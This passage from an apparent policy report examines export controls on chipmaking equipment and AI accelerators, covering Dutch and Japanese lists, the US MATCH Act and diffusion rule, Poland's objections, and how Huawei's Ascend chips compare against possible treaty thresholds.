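The Dutch government can no longer drop the 1.50 threshold by itself, because that is now part of EU law. It can still loosen or remove the upper band without EU approval, although Washington would presumably object. Schreinemacher foresaw in 2023 that many EU members would see no direct reason to copy the Dutch list, since only a few countries have such machines.

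### How independent the two lists were

Legally, each government acted alone. Neither the Japanese summary nor the Dutch letter mentions the United States or China, and the Dutch government called its step "country-neutral" in *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

The technical entries are so similar that it is hard to believe the two governments wrote them independently. In 2023 both countries controlled machines that grow thin crystal layers of silicon if they worked at 685 degrees or less and kept the wafer in a vacuum of 0.01 pascals or an equally clean gas. In 2025 both deleted the vacuum condition and the words about silicon with added carbon. The Dutch published these edits in January, in Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp van 13 januari* (2025), and the Japanese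 published theirs in April. The same two revisions added wafer inspection machines with matching figures, such as defects of 21 nanometres and an electron beam resolution of 1.65 nanometres. Both also extended controls to add-ons that raise an immersion machine's output by as little as 1%.

The United States is the most likely common source of the Dutch and Japanese limits. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, describes how the United States turned from the large export control groups to smaller groups of like-minded states because consensus in the large groups had become so difficult. Congress wanted allies to take part because it worried about foreign availability, the same worry that had shaped the supercomputer debate.

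Washington also offered some allies an exemption from its own controls. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended American licensing to certain chipmaking machines made abroad. The rule covers machines made with American technology and machines containing parts, such as chips, that nobody could make without it. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The Bureau exempted equipment shipped from Japan and the Netherlands, among other countries, so Tokyo Electron and ASML dealt with their own governments, while firms in countries without an exemption had to apply to Washington. The Dutch published their next extension six weeks later. That is little time to write several pages of technical entries, so officials had probably agreed on much of the text beforehand.

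The 2024 dates fit the same pattern. The Dutch gazette published the wider overlay band on 6 September, the same day the Bureau created its licence exception for countries with equivalent controls.

American pressure did not produce identical policies, though. For about a year the Dutch threshold left out machines that the American one covered, and The Hague accepted the American figure only when it could issue the licences itself. It has also refused to restrict sales and servicing in China any further. Japan's independence is harder to judge, because the published documents list the controlled equipment but don't show how often the ministry refuses a Chinese buyer. Equipment sales to China have continued, and Hindustan Times reports that Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue there than ASML does.

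Both states kept the decision on each licence and the right to give their own reasons. The Dutch reasons had to fit EU law, which lets a member state add goods to a national list only for public security or human rights. Schreinemacher aimed to preserve Dutch technological leadership, much as an American official might aim to preserve American leadership. Because of this limit in EU law, the published rule omits that aim and refers instead to the long-term security interests of the Netherlands and its allies.

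### What China bought and how it answered

Chinese factories bought chipmaking machines while they could. They accounted for about 15% of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times, and they bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. By one estimate, they now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of these machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances. Still, governments tightened the rules in steps over several years, which gave buyers plenty of warning, and export rules do not affect machines that are already installed.

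A government can come closest to controlling installed machines by limiting their servicing, because ASML's customers need its engineers, spare parts and software updates to keep the machines running.

Beijing's official replies have been indirect. In 2023 it imposed export controls on gallium and germanium, two minerals that chipmakers need. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) called these controls potentially related to the Dutch rule, a link that Beijing never confirmed. Under decrees from 2026, Beijing can severely punish a foreign firm that walks away from a contract because another country's sanctions require it. IO+ points out that ASML could therefore have to break either American or Chinese rules.

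China has also been replacing foreign equipment with its own. The broker Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Hindustan Times. The controls probably sped this up, though Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before they began.

### The MATCH Act

The exchange of exemptions for matching controls depended on the American government keeping its own list up to date. It stopped doing so after December 2024, and ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that the Trump administration has been reluctant to update the controls and has even considered relaxing them. Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to fill the gap. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology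 Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). On 12 November three House committee chairmen jointly called on Congress to pass it through the annual defence bill, as Zhang reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026). In December Congress had not yet decided whether to do so, according to Hindustan Times.

The *MATCH Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. American officials would first ask allied governments to adopt countrywide controls of their own, or other controls and licensing policies "having the same practical effect", in the bill's words. According to Zhang, the Senate's version would give allies 150 days, or up to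 240 in some circumstances. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to foreign machines. Repairs, software updates and other services at designated Chinese factories would need licences, which officials would normally refuse.

CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* identifies ASML, Nikon and Canon as the bill's main targets. The bill's sponsors want to stop China from buying equipment abroad that American companies are not allowed to sell it.

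ASML has the most obvious stake. It expects China to provide about 20% of its net sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025, according to Zhang. IO+ reports that the usual estimate of the loss is $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year in servicing revenue alone, but that up to $9 billion in total Chinese sales, including machines, could be at risk.

Supporters of the bill see DUV machines as the easiest place to stop China's production of AI chips. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, also argues that Beijing will use the machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. But ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, expects that cutting off sales would make Chinese rivals build their own machines sooner. Critics add that Chinese engineers could take apart and copy machines that ASML no longer services.

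David Dai of Bernstein told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. If he is right, more DUV machines would let China make more accelerators but not much better ones. A sales ban would then limit how many more Ascends SMIC could make, and a servicing ban would threaten its current Ascend production. Both would also hit ordinary chips, since China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, a mature type used in cars and consumer electronics. The case for the bill is therefore strongest over the next few years, while Dassen's argument gets stronger with time because it depends on Chinese toolmakers eventually producing machines that work.

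The Dutch government objects to the method as well as the cost. Its foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was working to keep the bill from passing. *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense'* (Chen, 2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a Reuters report that Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December and planned to raise it at the G20 summit in Miami. The EU's trade commissioner also voiced serious concerns, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in a quarrel between allies, but Dutch officials have said much the same to Western reporters. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a Dutch foreign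 ministry spokesperson who told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners".

The American decision to sell H200s to China has made it harder for Washington to argue for limits on chipmaking equipment. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch politician, complained that the United States wants to block European machines while some of its own companies sell AI chips to China. Washington would have to reply that selling a machine is worse than selling a chip, because a machine keeps producing chips for years. The distinction is reasonable, but the US government takes a quarter of the value of the H200 sales, and a Dutch minister who gave up ASML's revenue in China would get nothing comparable.

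Under the bill, the Dutch government could keep its country-neutral wording, because controls with the same practical effect would be enough. But it would have to refuse Chinese applications for nearly all DUV machines, and would lose the freedom it secured in 2024 to judge each application individually.

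## The 2025 US diffusion rule and the countries that buy their chips

The Dutch government could bargain with Washington because ASML makes machines that nobody else sells. Most countries have no such company and buy their accelerators from American firms. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to set how many each country could have by issuing its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule required a licence to export the most powerful category of AI chips anywhere in the world, but exempted some buyers and capped others. The Trump administration dropped it four months later, before companies had to comply. Even so, it prompted importing states to say publicly what they disliked about a limit on their chips.

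### Three groups of countries

The Bureau changed how it treated buyers but kept its existing test for which chips to control, including the threshold of 4,800. It exempted gaming cards from the new caps.

The first group had 18 members besides the United States. Ten were EU countries (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others were Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea and Taiwan. A company based in one of these places could receive chips without a licence once it signed a certificate promising not to pass them to anyone outside the group without American permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

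The third group consisted of countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, plus Macau. The rule kept the existing presumption that officials would refuse applications for these places.

The rule placed all other countries in a middle tier. De La Feld (2025) reported on the news site Eunews that the rule restricted more than 120 countries, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and 17 members of the EU.

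The Bureau gave two criteria for the first group. A government had to have measures against diversion, meaning chips reaching buyers that Washington would refuse. The country also had to be a place where companies would use advanced AI to further security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. The second criterion leaves a lot to judgement.

### How many chips a cap allowed

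Each country in the middle group could license chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million from 2025 through 2027. That is about 49,900 H200s, at a TPP of 15,840 each. In the earlier three-state example, the cap would not have applied to the lagging and leading states, but the importing state's 50,000 chips, at a TPP of 16,000 each, would have exceeded it by about 1%.

Because the Bureau fixed the cap in total processing performance (TPP), the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips improved. A country that bought only Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of 54,000, would have reached the cap at about 14,600 chips. Officials would normally have approved licences up to the cap and refused them beyond it. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the cap.

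A government could get its country's cap doubled by assuring Washington that it would protect the chips. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news site, reported that this meant aligning with the United States on export controls, clean energy and technology security.

Small orders needed no licence. A buyer could receive chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year if it bought them directly from an exporter and certified that it was within the limit.

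Large operators could apply for approval in advance. A company based in the first group could get a universal approval to build data centres anywhere outside the third group. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power in countries outside the first group and no more than 7% in any one of them, and an American company had to keep at least half in the United States. Companies from the middle group could get a national approval for one country at a time, with an allowance that grew every quarter until 2027. The Bureau set the allowance to lag about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

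| Limit | Total TPP | Equivalent in H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,700 |
| Nationally approved operator, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,700 |

Chips held by nationally approved operators did not count against the country cap, so the cap mainly limited buyers that had not gone through American vetting. By 2027, one approved operator could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all of that country's licensed buyers combined.

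Under the rule, an American cloud company with a million H200s could have put 70,000 of them in Poland, while Polish companies without approval would have had to share fewer than 50,000. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, the Polish Institute of International Affairs saw protectionist themes in the rule, such as making sure that the world developed AI with American products. These figures give that reading some support. But the rule also made American cloud companies keep half their computing power in the United States, which a government that cared only about sales would not have done.

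### What an approved operator had to accept

To get approval, an operator needed a good security record or a credible plan for one. It could not have ties to the armed forces or intelligence services of countries in the third group. It also had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies based in those countries, which ruled out Huawei. It had to report its inventory twice a year, and American officials could review its records on site. Nationally approved operators had to provide a list of their customers.

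Applicants for national approval had to explain how they could verify that their chips were still in the country. The Bureau suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby secure servers. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a signal travels from Warsaw to a chip and back within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. Signals in cables are slower, so the real distance would be shorter.

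A treaty inspectorate would probably want much the same information as the diffusion rule would have required, namely a count of the chips, proof of their location and some idea of who uses them. But the rule would have sent all of it to one government, whose own companies compete for the same customers.

### Poland's complaint

The Polish government's replies to written questions from members of parliament are an unusually detailed record of an importing state's objections to the rule. Dariusz Standerski (2025), a state secretary in the digital ministry, wrote that the ministry knew of no consultation with Poland before the announcement. He called Poland's place in the second group "incomprehensible and unacceptable".

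Polish officials met American embassy staff the day after the announcement. The Poles said that Washington's closest allies were in the first group and that Poland was undoubtedly one of those allies. According to Standerski, the Americans could not tell them what had kept Poland out. Two days later, American officials suggested that they might review Poland's case, but gave no details.

Poland objected to the country group it was placed in. Standerski did not dispute the threshold or the use of TPP, and the cap was not an immediate problem. Polish government sources told Brussels Signal (*Not such close allies*, 2025) that the country was using less than 10% of its allowance, which would be fewer than 5,000 H200s. When a member of parliament asked what the ministry had done to raise the cap from 50,000 chips to 100,000, Standerski replied with a list of meetings about Poland's classification.

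Another member asked whether the limits might be due to Poland's failure to pass a cybersecurity law that would exclude high-risk suppliers. Standerski (2025) answered that Poland was a reliable partner whose cyber teams worked with the FBI and the National Security Agency and had helped expose Russian campaigns. He did not say whether the lack of such a law had contributed to the limits.

The classification could hurt Poland even with most of its cap unused. Polish diplomats told the Americans that it might put off investors. A cap that looks generous in 2025 can become tight if someone wants to build a large AI data centre in 2027. The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski, quoted in Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), took the rule to mean that countries in the middle group should forget about developing their own superintelligence. The Polish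 technology industry also asked for Poland to be moved to the first group, in the Polish Information Technology Society's *Letter to the United States Embassy* (2025).

### The split in the European Union

The European Commission objected within hours of the announcement. eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden's AI chip sales restrictions* quotes a joint statement by the commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, who said that the EU should be able to buy American chips "without limitations" and called it "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The Commission therefore opposed any cap on a member state. It did not oppose export thresholds in general, and the EU adopted its own ten months later.

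Virkkunen told Standerski that treating member states differently was incompatible with the EU's single market, and that the Commission expected Washington to put all of them in the first group. The certificate would have barred a German company that had received chips under the exemption from selling them to a Polish company without American permission, although goods normally move freely between the two countries. A Polish-owned company in Berlin could not have used the exemption.

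The countries' export laws also made the split hard to justify, because the same EU regulation on dual-use goods applies in Germany and Poland. US officials could have answered that each member state enforces the regulation itself, some better than others. According to Standerski, they never gave Poland that explanation.

Poland used its presidency of the EU Council to press the Commission to negotiate for the whole Union. In February the member states sent the Commission their national positions, and the Commission promised to raise the matter with the new US administration. On 12 May, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a European trade association, was still objecting to the unequal treatment of EU members and NATO allies.

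Poland and the Commission don't represent the whole middle group. A government that planned very large data centres, as the United Arab Emirates did, had much more reason to care about the size of its cap than Poland, which was far below its own.

### After the caps

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Poland had complained about its second-tier status, but its protests may not have caused the reversal. Nvidia and the main American chip industry association had also opposed the rule, and a new administration had little reason to defend its predecessor's last-minute policy.

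The Bureau issued three guidance documents the same day, which JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency, summarises in *第2次トランプ政権の輸出管理措置* (2025). One lists eleven new warning signs that a buyer may be diverting chips. Another warns that companies may need a licence to supply chips for training Chinese firms' models if they know the models will serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

The third document matters most to importing states. The Bureau presumes in it that anyone, anywhere, who deals in Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D without American permission is breaking US export law. It reasons that Huawei probably designed the chips with American software or had them made on American equipment, without the necessary licence. A company in Malaysia or Brazil that disliked Washington's terms could still buy from Huawei, but it would risk American penalties and perhaps losing its access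 to American suppliers.

With the caps gone, governments negotiated quantities case by case. The planned sale of 35,000 GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates would come to about 1.9 billion TPP if each is as powerful as a B300. That is more than twice the old country cap, but an approved operator there could have held the same amount by early 2026 under the diffusion rule, so the deal wasn't obviously more generous. The Emirates now needed a political decision in Washington, however, whereas the rule had set out the allowances and conditions in advance.

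*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reports that the EU also committed to buy large volumes of American AI chips to avoid higher US tariffs and export controls. In January 2025 the Commission had asked for the right to buy chips without limits. By April 2026 it was offering to buy them in return for better treatment.

The Bureau formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, along with the approved-operator programmes and the exception for small orders. The new rule does not cap any country's purchases. Polish and German data centres both need American permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, so in that respect the EU got the equal treatment it had asked for.

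Other importing states did worse. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Bureau cited the risk of diversion when it imposed licence requirements on Malaysia and four other countries. Chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless every company in the deal is preapproved, according to Holland & Knight. The diffusion rule would have let a Malaysian company apply for approval and know its allowance three years ahead. Now such a company must apply for licences that its American-owned competitors don't need.

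The Bureau can add more countries to the list, as The National Law Review notes. The Vanguard USA reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. It also reports that Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The minister's reasons may have been domestic, but Malaysia, an importing state, has decided without a treaty to demand disclosures close to those a treaty would require.

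### Bargaining with a supplier

The Polish government and the Commission asked why some allies ranked above others and wanted the same treatment for all. Neither proposed a different threshold. This fits the earlier example, in which the importing state had little to gain from a different threshold. Raising the American threshold from 4,800 to 6,000 would not have helped a Polish buyer that wanted H200s.

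The Commission later made the same complaint about AI models. In June 2026 Washington ordered the American AI company Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds. Virkkunen again said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk' after US AI order* (2026). The Commission warned that measures against the risks of advanced models should not discriminate against partners.

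The value of a promise of equal treatment also depends on how long it lasts. By November 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies, nearly 18 times the number of H200s that the diffusion rule would have let Poland license in three years. A government that accepted inspections in return for a place in the first group could reasonably worry that the next administration would let countries that had accepted no conditions buy the same chips.

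In all of this, importing states were bargaining with a supplier. The United States took on no duty to declare or limit the chips in its own data centres, apart from the share that its cloud companies had to keep at home, and it could change the terms without anyone's consent. Importing states could complain and comment. In treaty talks they could also refuse to sign, and might use that power to ask for things that Poland had no chance of getting in 2025, such as a guaranteed supply.

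They would also have to accept duties of their own, and the Polish record gives little evidence of how they would respond. The member of parliament who asked about the cap also asked whether the ministry had prepared any control or transparency measures to offer the Americans as a guarantee. Standerski replied that officials were still analysing the rule and would submit Poland's position by 15 May. The Bureau announced the end of the rule two days before that deadline.

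## China's position as the lagging producer

Chinese companies design and make their own accelerators, though weaker ones than American companies design. China can therefore fall back on domestic chips, while Poland and the European Commission had none and could only ask Washington for better terms. In 2026, Chinese officials kept out most of the H200s that Washington had agreed to sell. Beijing does not appear to have proposed a figure for a treaty threshold, so outsiders have to guess its preferences from Huawei's chips, the foreign chips that officials let in, and Chinese diplomats' complaints.

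### Huawei's chips against the three thresholds

Epoch AI uses Huawei as a proxy for the whole Chinese industry because Huawei is the country's leading designer. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate the country's market for AI servers.

Huawei publishes the speeds of its chips, so anyone can work out their TPP. The best version of the Ascend 950 does 547 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives its highest TPP, 8,752. Its rounded 4-bit speed gives 8,000, the figure that Epoch AI's comparison implies.

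| Huawei chip | On sale | TPP | Threshold of 4,800 | Threshold of 6,000 | Threshold of 14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 12,032 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ascend 950PR, 28 cores | March 2026 | 6,800 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ascend 950PR, 32 cores | 2026 | 7,776 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Ascend 950DT, 36 cores | Planned for late 2026 | 8,752 | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
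| Ascend 960DT | Planned for early 2027 | 16,000 (target) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Ascend 970 | Planned for late 2028 | 32,000 (target) | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Huawei's newest chip, the 950, has a lower TPP than its predecessor, the 910C. The 910C joins two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 950 joins two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei made the dies smaller because it now depends much more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's, and smaller dies are less likely to contain defects.

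Estimates of how far China lags differ. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report that relays The Wall Street Journal, says Nvidia's best chip is about four times as powerful as Huawei's best, while Epoch AI says 6.75 times. The two sources may have picked different Huawei chips, since Nvidia's B300 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000, which is 4.5 times that of the 910C and 6.75 times that of the 950.

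A difference of a few thousand TPP can matter a great deal. Both of the stronger 950s in the table fall between 7,000 and 9,000, so raising the threshold from the lower figure to the higher would exempt them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and the rest are 950s. A threshold of 6,000 would cover all of them, 9,000 would cover only the 910Cs, or 29%, and 14,000 would cover none. Any of these thresholds would cover most of Nvidia's production that year.

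Huawei could also get under a low threshold by splitting its chip. The 950 contains two equal logic dies, and in principle Huawei could sell each one separately. Half of the best version would have a TPP of 4,376, below even the American threshold of 4,800. The American rule would still cover the half-chip, because its performance density is about 11 and the rule's density clause starts at 5.92. The European and Japanese entries have no density clause, so they would not cover it.

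McGuire expected Huawei to pass the H200 in late 2027, but Huawei has since brought the first version of the Ascend 960 forward to the first quarter. If the chip meets its target of 16,000, it will be just above the H200's 15,840. The schedule is demanding. Epoch AI points out that the 960 uses the same manufacturing process as the 950, so the extra performance has to come from more silicon in each package, and a larger package can fail in more ways.

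Published speeds should also be read with caution. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied the Ascend 910B, the 910C's predecessor. The 910B's published speed at 16 bits was 80 trillion operations a second higher than the original 910's, a difference of 1,280 TPP, but the center attributed only three quarters of the gain to better hardware. Companies that want to sell chips have a reason to publish high speeds, but under a treaty both Huawei and Nvidia would have a reason to publish low ones.

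### How many accelerators China makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice the 800,000 it estimates for 2025. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would reach only 6% of Nvidia's total.

The Wall Street Journal's sources also gave 1.5 million, but the two estimates are not independent. Half of Epoch AI's total comes from a plan for 750,000 of the 950PR, which Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes as a production target. The Journal's account also includes a figure of 750,000 for the Ascend 950. If SMIC misses the target, both estimates are too high.

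An earlier forecast is in dies rather than chips. According to MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance*, a secondhand account of a Bloomberg report, Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. A die is one piece of silicon, and a 910C contains two, so 1.6 million dies would make at most about 800,000 910Cs. A treaty would have to specify which unit to count, since two honest officials could otherwise report numbers that differ by a factor of two.

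Huawei's expected revenue also casts doubt on the figure of 1.5 million chips. According to Tom's Hardware, the company expected about $12 billion from AI processors in 2026. That would be $8,000 per chip, but Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for the 950DT. The figures can be reconciled, because the forecast was based on orders already in hand and the 950PR may be much cheaper, but the number of chips could still be lower than 1.5 million.

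Analysts disagree more sharply about what stops Huawei from making more chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis argued that SMIC would soon have enough capacity, because Ascend production needed at most 20,000 wafers a month and SMIC's advanced lines would reach 45,000 by the end of 2025. But according to 聯合新聞網, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the main constraint from 2026 to 2028 was a lack of advanced manufacturing capacity, and that Chinese chips were otherwise only two years behind.

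Epoch AI attributes Huawei's low output of AI chips to a shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up what remains of them in 2026. Only about 240,000 of the Ascend chips Huawei makes that year will contain Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

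Epoch AI's explanation seems better because it accounts for Huawei's odd decision to devote half of its planned 2026 output to the 950PR, which uses slower memory that Chinese factories can supply in quantity. Liang would see late deliveries no matter which part was short.

The shortage of memory gives Beijing a small reason to favor TPP as the measure. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's 2026 output has about 200 times the raw computing power of Huawei's but only 71 times the memory bandwidth, counting only Ascend chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Huawei's chips therefore look weaker on TPP than on memory bandwidth, so a TPP threshold would cover fewer of them.

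### The H200s that Beijing kept out

Washington began allowing licensed H200 sales in January 2026. By early November some 600,000 of them were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large shipments to the mainland, as CNA reported in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

CNA also cites a July report in the technology publication The Information that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. The total might come to fewer than 200,000, although Chinese companies had asked for 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips. Officials wanted the companies to use Chinese chips first for inference, which means running trained models.

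Chinese officials seem to let foreign chips in where domestic ones work worst, which so far is in training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips. Inference has gone better. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 with software tuned for Ascend chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that Alibaba and Tencent offered it on their cloud services within hours.

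Chinese officials have also put pressure on buyers directly. The Journal's sources said that regulators had privately told companies to stop buying Nvidia chips while publicly raising doubts about the chips' security. Ding Xuexiang, a vice premier, reportedly warned big AI users that anyone who refused Chinese chips was a traitor. Officials were partly reacting to a remark by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that selling China Nvidia's "fourth best" product would keep it dependent on American technology, which senior officials took as an insult. The government has also pushed state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips.

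Chinese companies want more chips than they are getting. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on mainland China's unofficial market, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered over three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with American export rules.

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave investors no reason when the company stopped its licensed shipments to China.

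The H200s stored in Hong Kong have roughly two thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output, counting each H200 as one H100 because their TPP is about the same. The Chinese government would have let them in if it wanted computing power above all.

One explanation is that Beijing does not trust the supply after Washington's reversals on the H20 and moves in Congress to limit licences. A Chinese company that built its systems around the H200 could lose access to replacements at any time. Another is that officials want to guarantee Huawei's orders while it grows. Huawei currently sells everything it can make and has said domestic demand is too high for it to expand fully abroad, so the protection matters more for later years, when it will have more chips to sell.

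A promise of American chips is a weaker inducement for China than for an importing state such as Poland, which might accept inspections in return for guaranteed supply. Beijing has already been offered the chips without treaty inspections of its data centres, and took few of them. It could change its mind, particularly if foreign memory runs out and Huawei's output falls, and Chinese technology companies would certainly press it to.

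The stockpile would also be awkward to declare. Hong Kong is part of China, though it is a separate customs territory. If a treaty assigned chips to the state where they are located, Beijing might have to report 600,000 American accelerators that its officials had kept off the mainland.

### Discrimination, in the official complaints

Chinese officials complain mainly that American controls single China out. When Washington announced its rule on remote access to chips in November 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). He said the United States had overstretched the idea of national security, suppressed China's high-tech industries without justification and interfered in China's trade with other countries. The commerce ministry said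 the rule departed from the consensus between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

China makes a similar case in wider forums. It has sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful uses of technology, and its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes technological monopolies and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. Most UN members buy chips rather than make them, so they have reason to be receptive to this argument. But China hasn't rejected export control groups in principle. It has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate controls on nuclear exports, since 2004.

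Neither ministry objected to a performance figure in November. Similarly, the Polish government criticized its place in the American ranking but not the threshold. A treaty that bound both powers by the same rule would address much of Beijing's public criticism, whatever threshold it set. Beijing may still care about the number, since a government that wanted a threshold just above its own best chip would be unlikely to say so in a press briefing.

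### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China also controls exports, and in December 2024 it banned shipments of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for the Biden administration's widening chip controls. Chipmakers, satellite builders and arms manufacturers use these materials. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*.

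The ban named a single country, which is what Chinese diplomats object to in American rules. Beijing would answer, correctly, that it was retaliating, but the ban still makes China's complaint about discrimination look less like a principle it would defend even when doing so hurt its own interests.

Beijing has used the mineral controls as a bargaining tool, tightening and suspending them as talks required. It suspended the minerals ban in November 2025, after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a trade truce in South Korea. The Straits Times credits China's controls with helping make Washington back down in that year's trade war. In November 2026 Beijing extended a pause on further rare earth controls by two months, to 10 January (Fitzgerald 2026, *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*). On 24 November, a week after the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, it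 also extended the pause on the minerals ban, to 27 January.

China acted more mildly than it spoke. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* quotes Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, who thinks Beijing's priority is to stop the spiral of new American controls and that Trump is its best hope of doing so. Bringing back the rare earth controls would have wrecked the truce.

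Beijing can bargain over a treaty in a way that Warsaw could not, because American industry needs its minerals. Mineral export bans don't help negotiators set a chip threshold, since a ban on gallium contains no performance figure. The two governments' promises to each other have also been short, and a state that agreed to inspections in exchange for gallium or accelerators would want a commitment that lasted longer than two months.

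### Whether China would want a high threshold

In the three-state example, the lagging state wanted a threshold above its own best chip. China seems to have the same interest given today's products, because any threshold above 12,032 and up to 54,000 would exempt everything Huawei sells but cover Nvidia's B300.

Huawei's practice of linking many chips together makes a high threshold even more attractive to China. Its planned system of 8,192 Ascend 950s has a total TPP of about 65 million, equal to about 4,100 H200s and more than five times the 12 million limit in the American rule on remote access. Under a threshold of 14,000 TPP per chip, none of the system's chips would count, and China could install any number of them without declaring one.

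Beijing would also have a strong interest in keeping Huawei's chips out of any inspection, because inspectors could document how the company got around American controls. Epoch AI thinks this year's Huawei 910Cs contain a mixture of stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory.

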